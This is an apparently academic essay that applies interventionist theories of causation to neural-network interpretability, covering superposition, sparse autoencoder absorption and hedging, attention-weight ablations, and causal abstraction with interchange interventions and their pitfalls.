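The causal order of two variables can even reverse. In one of Janzing and Garrido Mejia's examples, the variables are the total amount of food that the rabbits in a hutch eat in a day and the amount per rabbit. When food is plentiful, the amount per rabbit causes the total. If ten rabbits eat 100 g each, adding ten more doubles the total without changing the amount per rabbit, while giving them all an appetiser raises both. When there are only 500 g of food a day, the total causes the amount per rabbit. Adding ten rabbits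 to the original ten then cuts the amount per rabbit from 50 g to 25 g without changing the total, while providing more food raises both.

On this approach, total cholesterol can be a cause of risk in some settings. Imagine a clinic where every available diet changes LDL and HDL in the ratio 3 to 2, and the only other treatments affect the risk score without affecting cholesterol. Raising the total by 10 then always adds 8 to the score, and the clinic's doctors can explain a patient's higher score by her higher total. This stops being true when a drug that raises only HDL becomes available. The drug changes both the total and its relation to the score, so it is neither of the two permitted types of action.

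The approach therefore gives up the idea that causal order belongs to the system alone, and its results depend heavily on which actions count as elementary. Janzing and Garrido Mejia describe an urn of red and blue balls. The elementary actions are swapping a ball for one of the other colour and adding or removing a red ball. By their definition, the number of blue balls causes the number of red ones. If people could add or remove blue balls instead of red ones, the order would be reversed. To add a blue ball in the original urn, someone has to add a red ball and then swap it for a blue one. If we counted these two steps as one elementary action, neither number would cause the other. Janzing and Garrido Mejia think that some actions really are more elementary than others, but say that the explanation for this has to come from outside their framework.

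They defend the derived order by showing that, if independent random processes control the actions, the variables satisfy the Causal Markov Assumption and researchers can connect them to other variables in an ordinary causal graph. This is a good reason to take the order seriously as a guide to prediction and control, but a weaker reason to call it causal when arithmetic alone links the variables. The total that the rabbits eat is the amount per rabbit multiplied by the number of rabbits, and Woodward requires a cause and its effect to be distinct. The appetiser caused the total to rise. We can also say that the total rose because each rabbit ate more, but this describes what the rise consisted in.

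## Dependence among activations, features and attention weights

Some variables inside a neural network are merely correlated, like the caretaker's switches, while others are related by arithmetic, like the café's tea, coffee and total sales. Which case applies depends on whether we describe the network by its activations, features or attention weights. Attention weights control how much each position in a text contributes to a later calculation.

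Activations in one layer are usually correlated because the network computes them all from the same input. They are still independently fixable, since software can overwrite them one at a time, but some of the resulting combinations never occur in ordinary use. For example, many networks apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If the restaurant-review network did this, no review could produce the activations (3.2, −2.4) that the researcher obtained by ablation.

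### Directions that overlap

Suppose the network's direction for liking the food is (0.6, 0.8), as before, and its direction for liking the staff is (0.8, 0.6). These directions are about 16 degrees apart, so steering the food readout from 3 to 5, as in the earlier example, also raises the staff readout from 4 to 5.92.

The size of this effect depends on the cosine of the angle between the directions. Let u and v be directions of length 1, and let c be the cosine of the angle between them. Adding a units of u raises the readout along u by a and the readout along v by a × c. For example, if a = 5 and c = 0.3, the readout along v rises by 1.5.

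To move only the first readout, the researcher has to subtract some of v as well. The smallest change that works is

a(u − cv) / (1 − c²)

and its length is a / √(1 − c²). This is about 1.05a when c = 0.3, 3.2a when c = 0.95 and 7.1a when c = 0.99. The squared length grows by the factor 1 / (1 − c²), just as correlation between two causes multiplies the variance of their estimated effects in a regression.

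In the restaurant example, the cosine is 0.96. Raising the food readout by 2 while keeping the staff readout at 4 takes the activations from (5, 0) to about (0.7, 5.7). The two readouts are therefore independently fixable. But this change moves the activations by about 7.1 units, and the later layers may never have received similar activations in training.

Overlap between directions is different from correlation between their readouts. Two directions can be at right angles while their readouts are highly correlated, for example because people who like the food also tend to like the staff. Steering along one direction would then leave the other's readout unchanged.

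### More features than dimensions

A layer can have only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has activations. Many researchers think networks represent more features than this, an idea known as superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two features and a single activation, h. The first feature adds 1 to h and the second subtracts 1, so a later layer can treat a positive value as the first feature and a negative value as the second.

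This fails only when both features are present, because h is then 0, just as it is when neither is present. If each feature is independently present on 5% of inputs, both are present on only 0.25%, so the arrangement works well for rare features. But a researcher can't intervene to make the network represent both at once, because no value of h represents both.

A layer with two activations can have three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart. The three directions sum to zero, so the three readouts always do too. If the researcher sets the first readout to 5 and the second to 1, the third has to be −6. She can't change the first while holding the other two fixed, because those two determine both activations.

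Woodward's amendment would not require the other two readouts to be held fixed, since arithmetic links them to the first. But "raise the first readout by 1" would then be ambiguous, like "raise total cholesterol by 10", because the other two would have to fall by a total of 1 and the researcher could split that fall between them in any way.

She could instead describe the layer by coefficients, with the activation vector as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by a coefficient for how much of the feature is present. Shi and colleagues show that a readout contains the feature's own coefficient plus "cross-talk" from every feature whose direction overlaps with it. When the directions are 120 degrees apart, the cosine is −½, so the first readout equals the first coefficient minus half of each of the others.

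| Coefficients | Readouts | Readouts with negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −½, −½) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (½, ½, −1) | (½, ½, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The three coefficients are independently fixable in the researcher's description, but the network can distinguish only some combinations because different ones can produce the same activations. Coefficients of (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0) both leave the activations at zero, so no later layer could respond differently to them. Setting negative readouts to zero gives the exact coefficients if only one feature is present, but gives ½ for each of two features whose coefficients are 1.

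Overlaps can be much smaller in a wide layer. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of d(d − m)/m on the total squared overlap among d directions in m dimensions. With 10,000 features and 1,000 activations, the typical cosine between two directions is at least about 0.03. In the best case, steering one feature by 5 shifts each of the 9,999 other readouts by about 0.15. Together, these shifts have a Euclidean length of about 15, three times the intended shift. They may still have no effect on later layers or the output, because a non-linear function can remove small values. A shift in another feature's readout therefore doesn't prove that the intervention is fat-handed.

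Correlated features can overlap more than this, and the overlap can be useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders, which are networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage from Wikipedia. The direction for "December" overlapped with the one for "Christmas", so the presence of "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". The directions for the twelve months formed a circle. Directions for words with related meanings clustered together, especially when the researchers compressed the inputs heavily or penalised large weights.

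A smaller test used twelve features whose correlations followed a circle. With fewer than six dimensions, the autoencoder arranged the features' directions in a circle too. With six to ten, it put features in opposite pairs, and with twelve it gave each feature a direction at right angles to the rest. The correlations were the same each time, so they influence the overlap between directions but don't fully determine it.

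If a language model stores "December" and "Christmas" in this way, steering towards "December" will also raise the readout for "Christmas". A researcher who wants to test "December" alone can remove this side effect by subtracting some of the "Christmas" direction, but then she also removes an association that the model may use in ordinary text.

### Correlated features in sparse autoencoders

The calculations above assume that we know the feature directions. In a trained network we usually don't, so researchers often estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on another network's activations. Its encoder converts an activation vector into a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each number by a learned direction and adds up the results to reconstruct the vector. The numbers are coefficients in the sense above, and each position in the list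 is called a latent. Training penalises reconstruction errors, and it either penalises active latents or limits how many can be active.

Training a sparse autoencoder to keep few latents active causes a problem when one feature occurs only with another. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, built a toy system with four orthogonal features. Feature A was present on 25% of inputs and each of the others on 5%. A sparse autoencoder with four latents recovered all four features when they were independent. But when feature B could occur only with A, A's latent did not activate on inputs containing B, and B's latent represented both features. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption.

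A calculation based on a derivation by Shi and colleagues shows how absorption can lower the penalty. In this example, feature A occurs alone on 20% of inputs and with feature B on 5%. If each feature has its own latent, the average total activity is 0.2 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30. If B's latent covers both features, the average falls to 0.25 and the reconstruction is just as accurate. The calculation doesn't prove that the best possible solution always involves absorption.

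Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. One latent seemed to respond to words beginning with S but did not activate on "short", where a latent for the word "short" was active instead. The second latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction that best predicted an initial S, about a fifth of the first latent's cosine, but the second latent was about five times as active. Removing the second latent made the model much less likely to give the correct first letter. This effect disappeared once the researchers had removed the initial-S component from the latent.

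Ablating latents could mislead someone who wants to know whether the model uses a word's first letter. If she ablates the "starts with S" latent while the model is spelling "short", nothing will change, because the latent is already at zero. If she ablates the "short" latent, she removes information about both the word and its first letter.

It is hard to say how common absorption is. In tests with first letters, Shi and colleagues report average rates of up to about 35%, but point out that the measure depends on three thresholds set by hand and that its false-positive rate has not been estimated. Chanin and colleagues think the measure probably misses cases, because it counts absorption only when the main latent does not activate at all and a single other latent activates in its place.

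Features can also merge without one of them requiring the other. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, gave a sparse autoencoder just one latent for two features at right angles. The first feature was present on 25% of inputs, and the researchers varied when the second occurred:

| Second feature | What the latent learned |
|---|---|
| Independent of the first | The first feature only |
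| Only with the first, on 20% of its occurrences | The first feature plus about a quarter as much of the second |
| 20% with the first, 10% without it | A mixture if the sparsity penalty was low, the first feature only if it was high |
| 10% with the first, 20% without it | The first feature minus some of the second |

They call this hedging, and it happens because a mixture can reconstruct the activations better on average. In the second row of the table, both features are present on 5% of all inputs. A latent for the first feature alone leaves out the second on those inputs, which gives an average squared error of 0.05. If we ignore the autoencoder's constant terms, adding a little under a quarter as much of the second feature to the latent reduces the error to about 0.038. Steering with this latent would be fat-handed, since adding four units of the first feature would also add about one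 unit of the second.

When the researchers added another latent, the autoencoder learned both of the merely correlated features correctly. But nobody knows how many latents an autoencoder would need for a language model. To look for hedging in Gemma-2-2B, they added 64 latents to trained autoencoders, continued the training, and measured how far the old latents' directions shifted along the new ones. The shift was larger than random directions would produce at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents, and it was largest in the narrow autoencoders. This evidence is indirect, because it shows that part of the old latents' content moved to the new ones, but not that the model itself represents the parts as separate features.

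Making the autoencoder wider reduces hedging but increases absorption. The 2025 paper describes an attempt to balance the two by training nested autoencoders and giving the narrower ones less weight. This improved several scores but did not eliminate either problem.

Sparse autoencoders can also fail when the features are independent. In simulations with uncorrelated features, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that three of four designs accounted for 71% of the variance in the activations while recovering only 7–9% of the true features. On real language models, autoencoders with some parts frozen at random values did as well as fully trained ones in tests of editing the model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues note that in a different test, on a known mechanism in the language model GPT-2, trained autoencoders did much better than a version with random directions. Even so,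 a successful edit is weak evidence that the network uses the edited direction as a feature.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate artificial activations from features that are correlated, hierarchical and in superposition, so that such methods can be checked against a known answer. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a version with 16,384 true features to test the scores researchers use to compare autoencoders. Shi and colleagues report that one of these scores, based on ablating latents to remove an unwanted correlation, ranked a perfect dictionary of 4,096 true features below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders.

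However, a merged latent can be correct. Shi and colleagues point out that the network itself may have merged the features, in which case a latent that separated them would misdescribe the network. If the restaurant-review network has only a general feature for a pleasant visit, steering that feature isn't fat-handed with respect to food and staff, because the network has no separate features for them.

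Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that what we can identify depends on which variations are available. They describe a method that recovers concepts from pairs of differing texts. If the texts' sentiment and topic always change together, the method can't recover the two separately. But researchers can often write texts that separate them, such as a review that praises the food and complains about the staff. This is easy to do, whereas separating the telescopic pole's height from the sun's angle required disconnecting a motor. If the activations and the output then differ in the right way between such texts, this is evidence that the network has two features.

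### Attention weights

Most language models are transformers, which use attention to combine information from different positions in a text. At each step, an attention mechanism calculates a score for every position it can draw on. It converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the vectors at those positions.

Suppose that there are three positions with weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and replace their vectors with the single numbers 10, 2 and 6. The average is 6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 7.2. A researcher who wants to remove the first position has several options:

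| What the researcher does | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 7.2 |
| Removes the first weight and rescales the others to sum to one | (0, 0.75, 0.25) | 3.0 |
| Gives the first weight to the third position | (0, 0.3, 0.7) | 4.8 |
| Sets the first weight to zero and leaves the others alone | (0, 0.3, 0.1) | 1.2 |

Rescaling is a fat-handed test of the first weight because it also raises the other weights. The output loses the first position's contribution of 6 but gains 1.8 from those increases. Only the last option changes one weight alone, but the resulting weights sum to 0.4, which never happens when the network runs without intervention.

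Whether the weights are independently fixable therefore depends on what "weight" means. If a weight is a share of the total, any two weights determine the third, but if it is the number by which the network multiplies a vector, software can set all three freely.

The scores are often better variables to intervene on. The usual formula, called softmax, makes each weight proportional to e raised to the power of its score. Setting the first score to minus infinity gives the weights (0, 0.75, 0.25). This is a surgical intervention on the first score, because the score affects the output only through the weights, and the changes in all three weights are its effects. The same edit is fat-handed as an intervention on the first weight.

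### Can attention weights explain an output?

People have often explained a network's output by highlighting the words with the largest attention weights. Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) argue in *Why Attention is Not Explanation* that such explanations can't be causal. Their paper is an early application of Woodward's theory to neural networks. They discuss Jain and Wallace (2019), who found that they could sometimes scramble a network's attention weights without making its predictions worse, and could find very different weights that gave the same output. They also discuss Serrano and Smith (2019), who could set many weights to zero, in some cases more than 90%, without affecting the network's performance.

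Grimsley and colleagues don't simply conclude from these results that attention has no effect. They argue that:

1. Causal explanation, on Woodward's account, requires surgical interventions, which hold the other relevant variables fixed.
2. Attention is one part of a larger system and depends on the layers before it.
3. The experiments changed the attention weights without holding everything else fixed, and researchers have no way of doing so.
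4. So nobody can establish a causal link between attention and the output, and attention can't provide a causal explanation.

They recommend that researchers look for non-causal explanations instead, such as mathematical ones.

The argument leaves out the fact that attention weights sum to one, which would have given it a better example of a manipulation that isn't surgical. Step 3 is doubtful as it stands, because overwriting the attention weights in a trained network leaves the input and all earlier activations unchanged. Later activations may change, but Woodward's definition of an intervention allows this because they lie on the path from the weights to the output.

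Grimsley and colleagues seem to require that the variables between a cause and its effect stay fixed too. They use a diagram in which D affects H only through other variables. They say that surgical intervention can't explain this relation because nobody can hold those variables fixed and still change H by changing D. But this shows only that D isn't a direct cause of H. Woodward also recognises contributing causes, for which only the variables off the path from cause to effect have to stay fixed. Otherwise, pressing a light switch couldn't explain why a lamp came on, because the switch works through the current in the wire.

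The results from 2019 are also compatible with attention being a cause, because Woodward's definition requires only that some intervention on the weights would change the output. If the numbers at the three positions were all 5, the output would be 5 for any weights that sum to one, but if the numbers were 10, 2 and 6, the output would depend heavily on the weights. Attention weights can therefore affect a network's output on some inputs and not on others.

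In a reply to Jain and Wallace, also from 2019, Wiegreffe and Pinter found that some of the tasks were so easy that equal attention weights worked just as well. On the other tasks, the attention weights had much less room to vary when they were trained together with the rest of the network. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights while holding the rest of the model fixed. Grimsley and colleagues endorse this objection, but it is the opposite of the objection in step 3, that the experiments held too little fixed.

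The two complaints concern different questions. A researcher should keep the rest of a trained network as it is to find out what it would do with other attention weights, but she has to retrain the network to find out what attention patterns it could have learned.

Grimsley and colleagues are right that highlighting words is not enough to explain a prediction. An attention weight applies to the vector at a position, and earlier layers may have mixed information from other words into that vector. A large weight on "delicious" in a restaurant review therefore doesn't show that the word itself raised the predicted rating. The researcher would have to change the word to test that.

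Joshi and colleagues argue, more moderately, that interventions inside a network can support claims about how an edit changes the output on the prompts tested, but not claims that the researcher has found the only mechanism or that the result will hold on new prompts. This seems a better standard than ruling out causal explanation altogether. In the example with three positions, the researcher can explain the fall from 7.2 to 3.0 by saying that she removed the first score. She would have to test other texts to find out whether the network generally relies on that position.

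## Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Researchers who edit a network often want to conclude that it computes with a particular variable, for example that it adds three numbers by first adding the first two. This is a stronger claim than that the edit changed the output on certain prompts. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something. The part must carry information about that thing, the system must use this information in its task, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the thing. A readout that always matches the sum of the first two numbers meets the first condition, and interchange interventions test the second.

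Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher hypothesizes that one group of activations, or site, holds the sum of the first two and that later layers add the third. She runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, where the first two numbers sum to 3 and the output is 6. She then runs it on 4, 5 and 6, where the first two sum to 9, and copies the activations at the site from this second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the output of the first run changes from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12.

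But she would also get 12 if the site held the sum of the last two numbers, because 1 + 11 = 12. Each number is 3 higher in the second run, so replacing the sum of any two adds 6. The Stanford AI Lab explains the method with the inputs 1, 3, 5 and 4, 5, 6, which avoid this problem. The output should then be 14 if the site holds the sum of the first two numbers, 13 if it holds the sum of the first and third, and 12 if it holds the sum of the last two.

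### Intervening and translating

The general theory behind this test is causal abstraction. It relates a detailed model L, such as the network, to a simpler model H, such as the algorithm that adds the first two numbers and then the third. One map, τ, translates states of L into states of H. Another map, ω, translates each allowed intervention on L into an intervention on H. H is an abstraction of L if, for every allowed intervention i,

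τ(result of running L with i) = result of running H with ω(i)

In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the resulting state gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then performing it on the algorithm. Suppose the activation h is twice the partial sum, the activation k is the third number, and the output is h/2 + k. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, h is 6 and k is 3. Setting h to 18 gives an output of 12, and τ translates this state into a partial sum of 9, a third number of 3 and a total of 12. ω translates "set h to 18" into "set the partial sum to 9", which also gives a total of 12 when performed on the algorithm.

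Paul Rubenstein and colleagues introduced this condition for hard interventions in 2017, calling it "exact transformation". In 2019, Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined a stricter relation, constructive abstraction, in which each variable in the simple model has its own group of low-level variables and no two groups overlap. The stricter relation matters for claims about where a network stores something because, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, an exact transformation shows that two models agree under matching interventions, but not where the detailed model represents each high-level variable.

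Geiger and colleagues extended the theory to interventionals, so that it also covers variables spread over many activations. Other researchers have proposed further versions, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) derives many of them as special cases of one definition.

According to Geiger and colleagues, we can build any constructive abstraction by ignoring some variables, merging others into groups, and merging some of the values each group can take. They illustrate these steps with a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, x and y. One activation holds x − y if this is positive and 0 otherwise, another does the same for y − x, and a third holds x + y. The output is half the sum of all three. For 3 and 5, the activations are 0, 2 and 8, and the output is 5. The simplified algorithm checks whether x is larger, then outputs x if it is and y if it isn't.

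We can always tell from the first two activations which number is larger. Now replace them with their values from a run on 5 and 3, which are 2 and 0. The network still outputs (2 + 0 + 8) / 2 = 5. But if we make the corresponding change to the algorithm, so that it treats x as the larger number, it outputs 3. Geiger and colleagues call the algorithm a constructive abstraction of this network, but this seems mistaken, because the network uses the size of the difference between the numbers and doesn't use the information about which one is larger.

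### Interchange intervention accuracy

Researchers can rarely try every interchange intervention. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand that takes four shapes, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon, and outputs whether the first two are related in the same way (same or different) as the last two. The network has only 81 possible inputs, but each test of the algorithm's two intermediate variables together uses three inputs, one for the run that receives the patches and one for each patch, so there are 81³ = 531,441 combinations.

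For larger networks, researchers sample interchange interventions and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the proportion after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the patch always comes from a run on the same input, nothing changes, and the measure is the network's ordinary accuracy.

A network's ordinary accuracy and its interchange intervention accuracy can differ greatly. Suppose a network adds three digits with 100% accuracy, but the site that supposedly holds the sum of the first two actually holds the sum of the last two. Its output after a patch will match the algorithm's only if the first and third digits change by the same amount from one run to the other. With random digits from 0 to 9, this happens 6.7% of the time, which is the network's interchange intervention accuracy.

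If the first and third digits were always equal in the test inputs, however, the second figure would also be 100%, so correlated inputs can make a false hypothesis look perfect. The score also has to be compared with chance, which is 50% for a task with two equally common answers. An average can also hide a pattern, since 90% could mean that the network fails occasionally on all kinds of inputs or that it always fails on one kind.

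### What has to be independent

Interchange interventions don't require the algorithm's variables to be statistically independent. Suppose an algorithm takes three numbers, x, y and z, and calculates

a = x + y  
b = y + z  
c = x − z

It then outputs a + b + c. Since c always equals a − b, any two of these variables determine the third in every ordinary run. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the values of a, b and c are 3, 5 and −2, and the output is 6. For the inputs 4, 5 and 1, the values of a, b and c are 9, 6 and 3.

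At least three different networks could produce the same outputs as this algorithm. The first stores a, b and c at separate sites and calculates each from the inputs. The second also has three sites, but calculates c from a and b. The third has sites only for a and b, and outputs 2a, which is always equal to a + b + c. If we patch values from the second input into a run on the first, the networks behave differently:

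| Network | No patch | a becomes 9 | c becomes 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c calculated from x and z | 6 | 12 | 11 |
| c calculated from a and b | 6 | 18 | 11 |
| No site for c | 6 | 18 | Not possible |

Only the first network matches the algorithm. In the second, raising a to 9 also raises c to 4, so the output is 9 + 5 + 4 = 18. In both networks, though, someone can change c while a and b stay the same, so the variables are independently fixable. The tie between them is causal, because the equation c = a − b holds in ordinary runs as a result of how the network calculates the three values, just as a motor made the telescopic pole's height follow the sun's angle.

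In the third network, "c" is only a name for a − b. We can set a − b to 3 by raising a to 8, which gives an output of 16, or by lowering b to 0, which leaves the output at 6. The instruction "set c to 3" is therefore ambiguous, like "raise total cholesterol by 10".

So the method needs a separate site for each variable, which is why constructive abstraction requires groups that don't overlap. It also needs inputs that give the variables different values. The inputs 4, 5 and 6 would not test c, because x − z is −2 for them too.

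Setting c to 3 while a is 3 and b is 5 produces an off-distribution state, although each value occurs in some ordinary run. This is harmless here because these networks add whatever numbers they receive, but a trained network may respond to such a combination in a way unrelated to its normal behaviour.

### Allowed interventions and the exclusion argument

According to the exclusion argument, a decision can't cause an arm to rise, because nobody can change the decision while holding the brain process fixed. Causal abstraction avoids this requirement by putting the higher-level and lower-level variables in different models. Suppose the partial sum in the addition network is the sum of two activations, so it is 9 when they are 4 and 5 and also when they are 6 and 3. The sum is a variable in the algorithm and the activations are variables in the network, so testing the sum never requires us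 to hold the activations fixed.

Under the definition, every allowed way of setting the sum to 9 must have the same effect on the output, much as Woodward requires of higher-level causes.

If pairs of activations that sum to 9 have different effects, "set the sum to 9" means "set the activations to 4 and 5, or to 6 and 3, or to another pair with that sum", and its effect depends on how likely each pair is. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) calls this a disjunctive intervention. It reports that Pearl considered the problem for a single causal model in 2017 and concluded that precise probabilities would require ad hoc metaphysical assumptions.

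Whether a model is a good abstraction depends on which interventions we allow. In the clinic where every diet changed LDL and HDL in the same ratio, a model with only total cholesterol and the risk score would be a good abstraction, but it would stop being one if we also allowed the drug that raises only HDL.

In their account of interchange interventions, Geiger and colleagues interpret an activation in terms of the algorithm only if some input produces it. This is reasonable, because the algorithm provides no interpretation of any other activation. But the claim that the network implements the algorithm then covers only activations that inputs produce, and a researcher who steers the network's activations far outside that set can't rely on it.

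Abstraction also doesn't settle the dispute about whether a decision has causal powers of its own. That dispute doesn't arise for networks, because nobody thinks a partial sum has effects beyond those of the activations that encode it.

### Aligning almost any network with almost any algorithm

Trained networks rarely store each variable in its own group of activations. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that researchers found no constructive abstraction in a network trained to compare pairs of objects until they rotated the space of its activations. The researchers used distributed alignment search, which adjusts the rotation step by step to reduce the number of cases where the patched network's output differs from the algorithm's, then tests the rotation on new pairs of inputs. This search selects an intervention because it has the predicted effect, whereas an experimenter normally chooses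 an intervention before seeing its effect.

A rotation is only one kind of map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if we allow any invertible map, we can align almost any network with any algorithm for its task. They make five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. In every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
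3. Every layer has some activations that would produce each possible output.
4. The algorithm's steps can fit into the network in the right order.
5. The network does the task correctly.

The rough argument starts from the second assumption, which implies that the activations on 1, 2 and 3 identify that input completely. A map can therefore translate them into two variables, the partial sum 3 and a label meaning "the input was 1, 2, 3". Replacing the partial sum with 9 but keeping the label gives a combination that no ordinary input produces, so the map can translate it back into any unused activations. By the third assumption, some of these produce the output 12, so the map can be built to use them. Agreement with the algorithm then depends entirely on how the map treats off-distribution states.

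Sutter and colleagues also tested how easily such maps can be learned. In a three-layer network trained to compare pairs of objects, linear maps did substantially worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which would normally suggest that the network holds the intermediate variables early on. Non-linear maps, however, were close to perfectly accurate in every layer. The most complex maps achieved over 80% accuracy even in untrained networks with random weights.

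They tested language models from the Pythia family with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to". The algorithm first determines the order of the names and then chooses the recipient's name. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialized models of every size, although only the models with 160 million parameters or more ever learned the task. The largest model began to learn it after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start. Linear maps came close to this accuracy only when training was complete.

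When a network can't do a task but the patched network does it perfectly, the map has presumably supplied the missing computation. An algorithm can't be an abstraction of a network that gives different answers when nobody intervenes, so researchers should also report the network's accuracy without interventions to rule out these cases. This check doesn't help with networks that do the task well but may use a different method.

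With every kind of map, accuracy stayed around 50% for an algorithm that compares pairs by copying the first object and then working out the answer in a single step. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps being too small. Accuracy was also low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in the search. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data.

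### Are linear maps enough?

One response is to allow only simple maps. Sutter and colleagues say that restricting the maps to linear ones may be sensible if there is reason to believe the network encodes the relevant features linearly. Without such a reason, they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept in return for greater accuracy. They note that researchers faced and never settled the same problem with probes, which are small models trained to predict a variable from a network's activations.

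Even a linear map can be misleading. Suppose a network stores the partial sum x + y at site s and the total x + y + z at site t, and its output copies t. Overwriting s doesn't change the output, so the network doesn't use the partial sum.

However, a researcher could describe the same sites by the variables s and t − s. In the run on 1, 2 and 3, s is 3 and t is 6, so both variables equal 3. She replaces the first with 9, from the run on 4, 5 and 6, and leaves the second at 3. Translating back gives s = 9 and t = 12, and the network outputs 12, as the hypothesis predicted. The same thing happens with any other inputs, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. (Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a logic circuit with much the same structure.)

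The effect of s, like that of total cholesterol, depends on what we hold fixed. If we hold t fixed, s has no effect, but if we hold t − s fixed, raising s by 6 adds 6 to the output. The map we choose before the experiment therefore determines whether we find that s has an effect.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that this can happen in language models. They imagine adding an activation to a model that records whether a sentence's subject is masculine (−1) or feminine (+1) but is not connected to anything later in the model. The model also has a direction that determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. Suppose the readout for number is −0.5 for singular and +0.5 for plural (invented values). A researcher patches along a direction halfway between the gender and number directions.

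The sentences "The woman next to the counter" and "The man next to the counter" differ by 2 in gender and not at all in number. But when she patches from the first into the second, the patch moves the activations along the combined direction, so it adds 1 to gender and 1 to number. The number readout rises from −0.5 to +0.5, and the model predicts "are" instead of "is". It looks as if the model uses the subject's gender to choose between singular and plural verbs.

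In this example, ordinary sentences would reveal the error, because the model still predicts "is" after "The woman next to the counter". If half of the sentences are about women and the researcher pairs them at random, the supposed rule is 75% accurate, since it fails whenever both sentences are about women. If she only pairs sentences about a man with sentences about a woman, the rule is 100% accurate.

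The same paper reports that distributed alignment search found such "parasite features" in trained models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. The search used linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. The paper concludes that high accuracy under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of the network. A related dispute concerns patching along a single direction or subspace.

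### Generalising to new cases

Geiger, Harding and Icard respond differently to the theorem, which they compare to older arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a careless definition, almost any physical object would count as running almost any program. They accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some suitable map exists, rather than tightening the definition. Such a map still lets someone control the network's output in the way the algorithm describes, and answer what-if-things-had-been-different questions about the algorithm's variables. They think a purely interventionist account can't require more, at least for explaining one precisely defined behaviour of one system at one time.

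We usually observe a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to know what it will do with new inputs or after more training. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes are related in the same way as two faces. If we explain this by saying that she compares the shapes, compares the faces, and then compares the results, we should expect her to succeed with arrows too, if she can tell up from down. An algorithm that fits the original tests only through a contrived map gives us no reason to expect this. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore say that a claim that a system implements an algorithm can be true without explaining much, and that a good explanation should help to predict new cases.

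The non-linear map that worked on familiar names failed on new ones, which supports their view. They also cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who located variables with linear maps and used them to help predict how a model would behave on altered versions of a task.

Generalisation is a good test, but it isn't enough. The map that uses s and t − s works for every set of three numbers, including untried ones, even though the network doesn't use s to produce its output. Geiger, Harding and Icard could reply that the algorithm would lead to bad predictions about further training. If training scrambled the partial sum s, a network that used it would start to make mistakes, but one that copied t wouldn't.

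Overwriting s while leaving t unchanged would tell these networks apart more quickly. This is easy in a made-up example with two labelled sites. In a trained network, the researcher would first have to find which directions the later layers respond to.

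## Experiments on the side effects of interventions in networks

To find a direction that later layers respond to, researchers often search for one that changes the output as predicted when they patch it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that such a search can find a direction that plays no part in the network's ordinary runs. They illustrate this with a small network that copies its input x:

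h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x  
output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Only h₃ carries the input to the output. They call h₁ disconnected, because it varies with the input but its output weight is zero. They call h₂ dormant, because it never changes, though it would affect the output if it did.

Now take a run on the input 1 and patch it from a run on 5, along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂:

1. The activations are (1, 0, 1) on the input 1 and (5, 0, 5) on the input 5.
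2. The sum h₁ + h₂, which is proportional to the readout along this direction, is 1 in one run and 5 in the other.
3. To raise the sum by 4, the patch adds 2 to h₁ and 2 to h₂, so the activations become (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

This is what the network outputs on 5, although h₃ is still 1. The whole difference between the two runs came from h₁, which can't affect the output, but the patch wrote half of that difference into h₂, which can affect it. Patching h₁ or h₂ alone would have left the output at 1.

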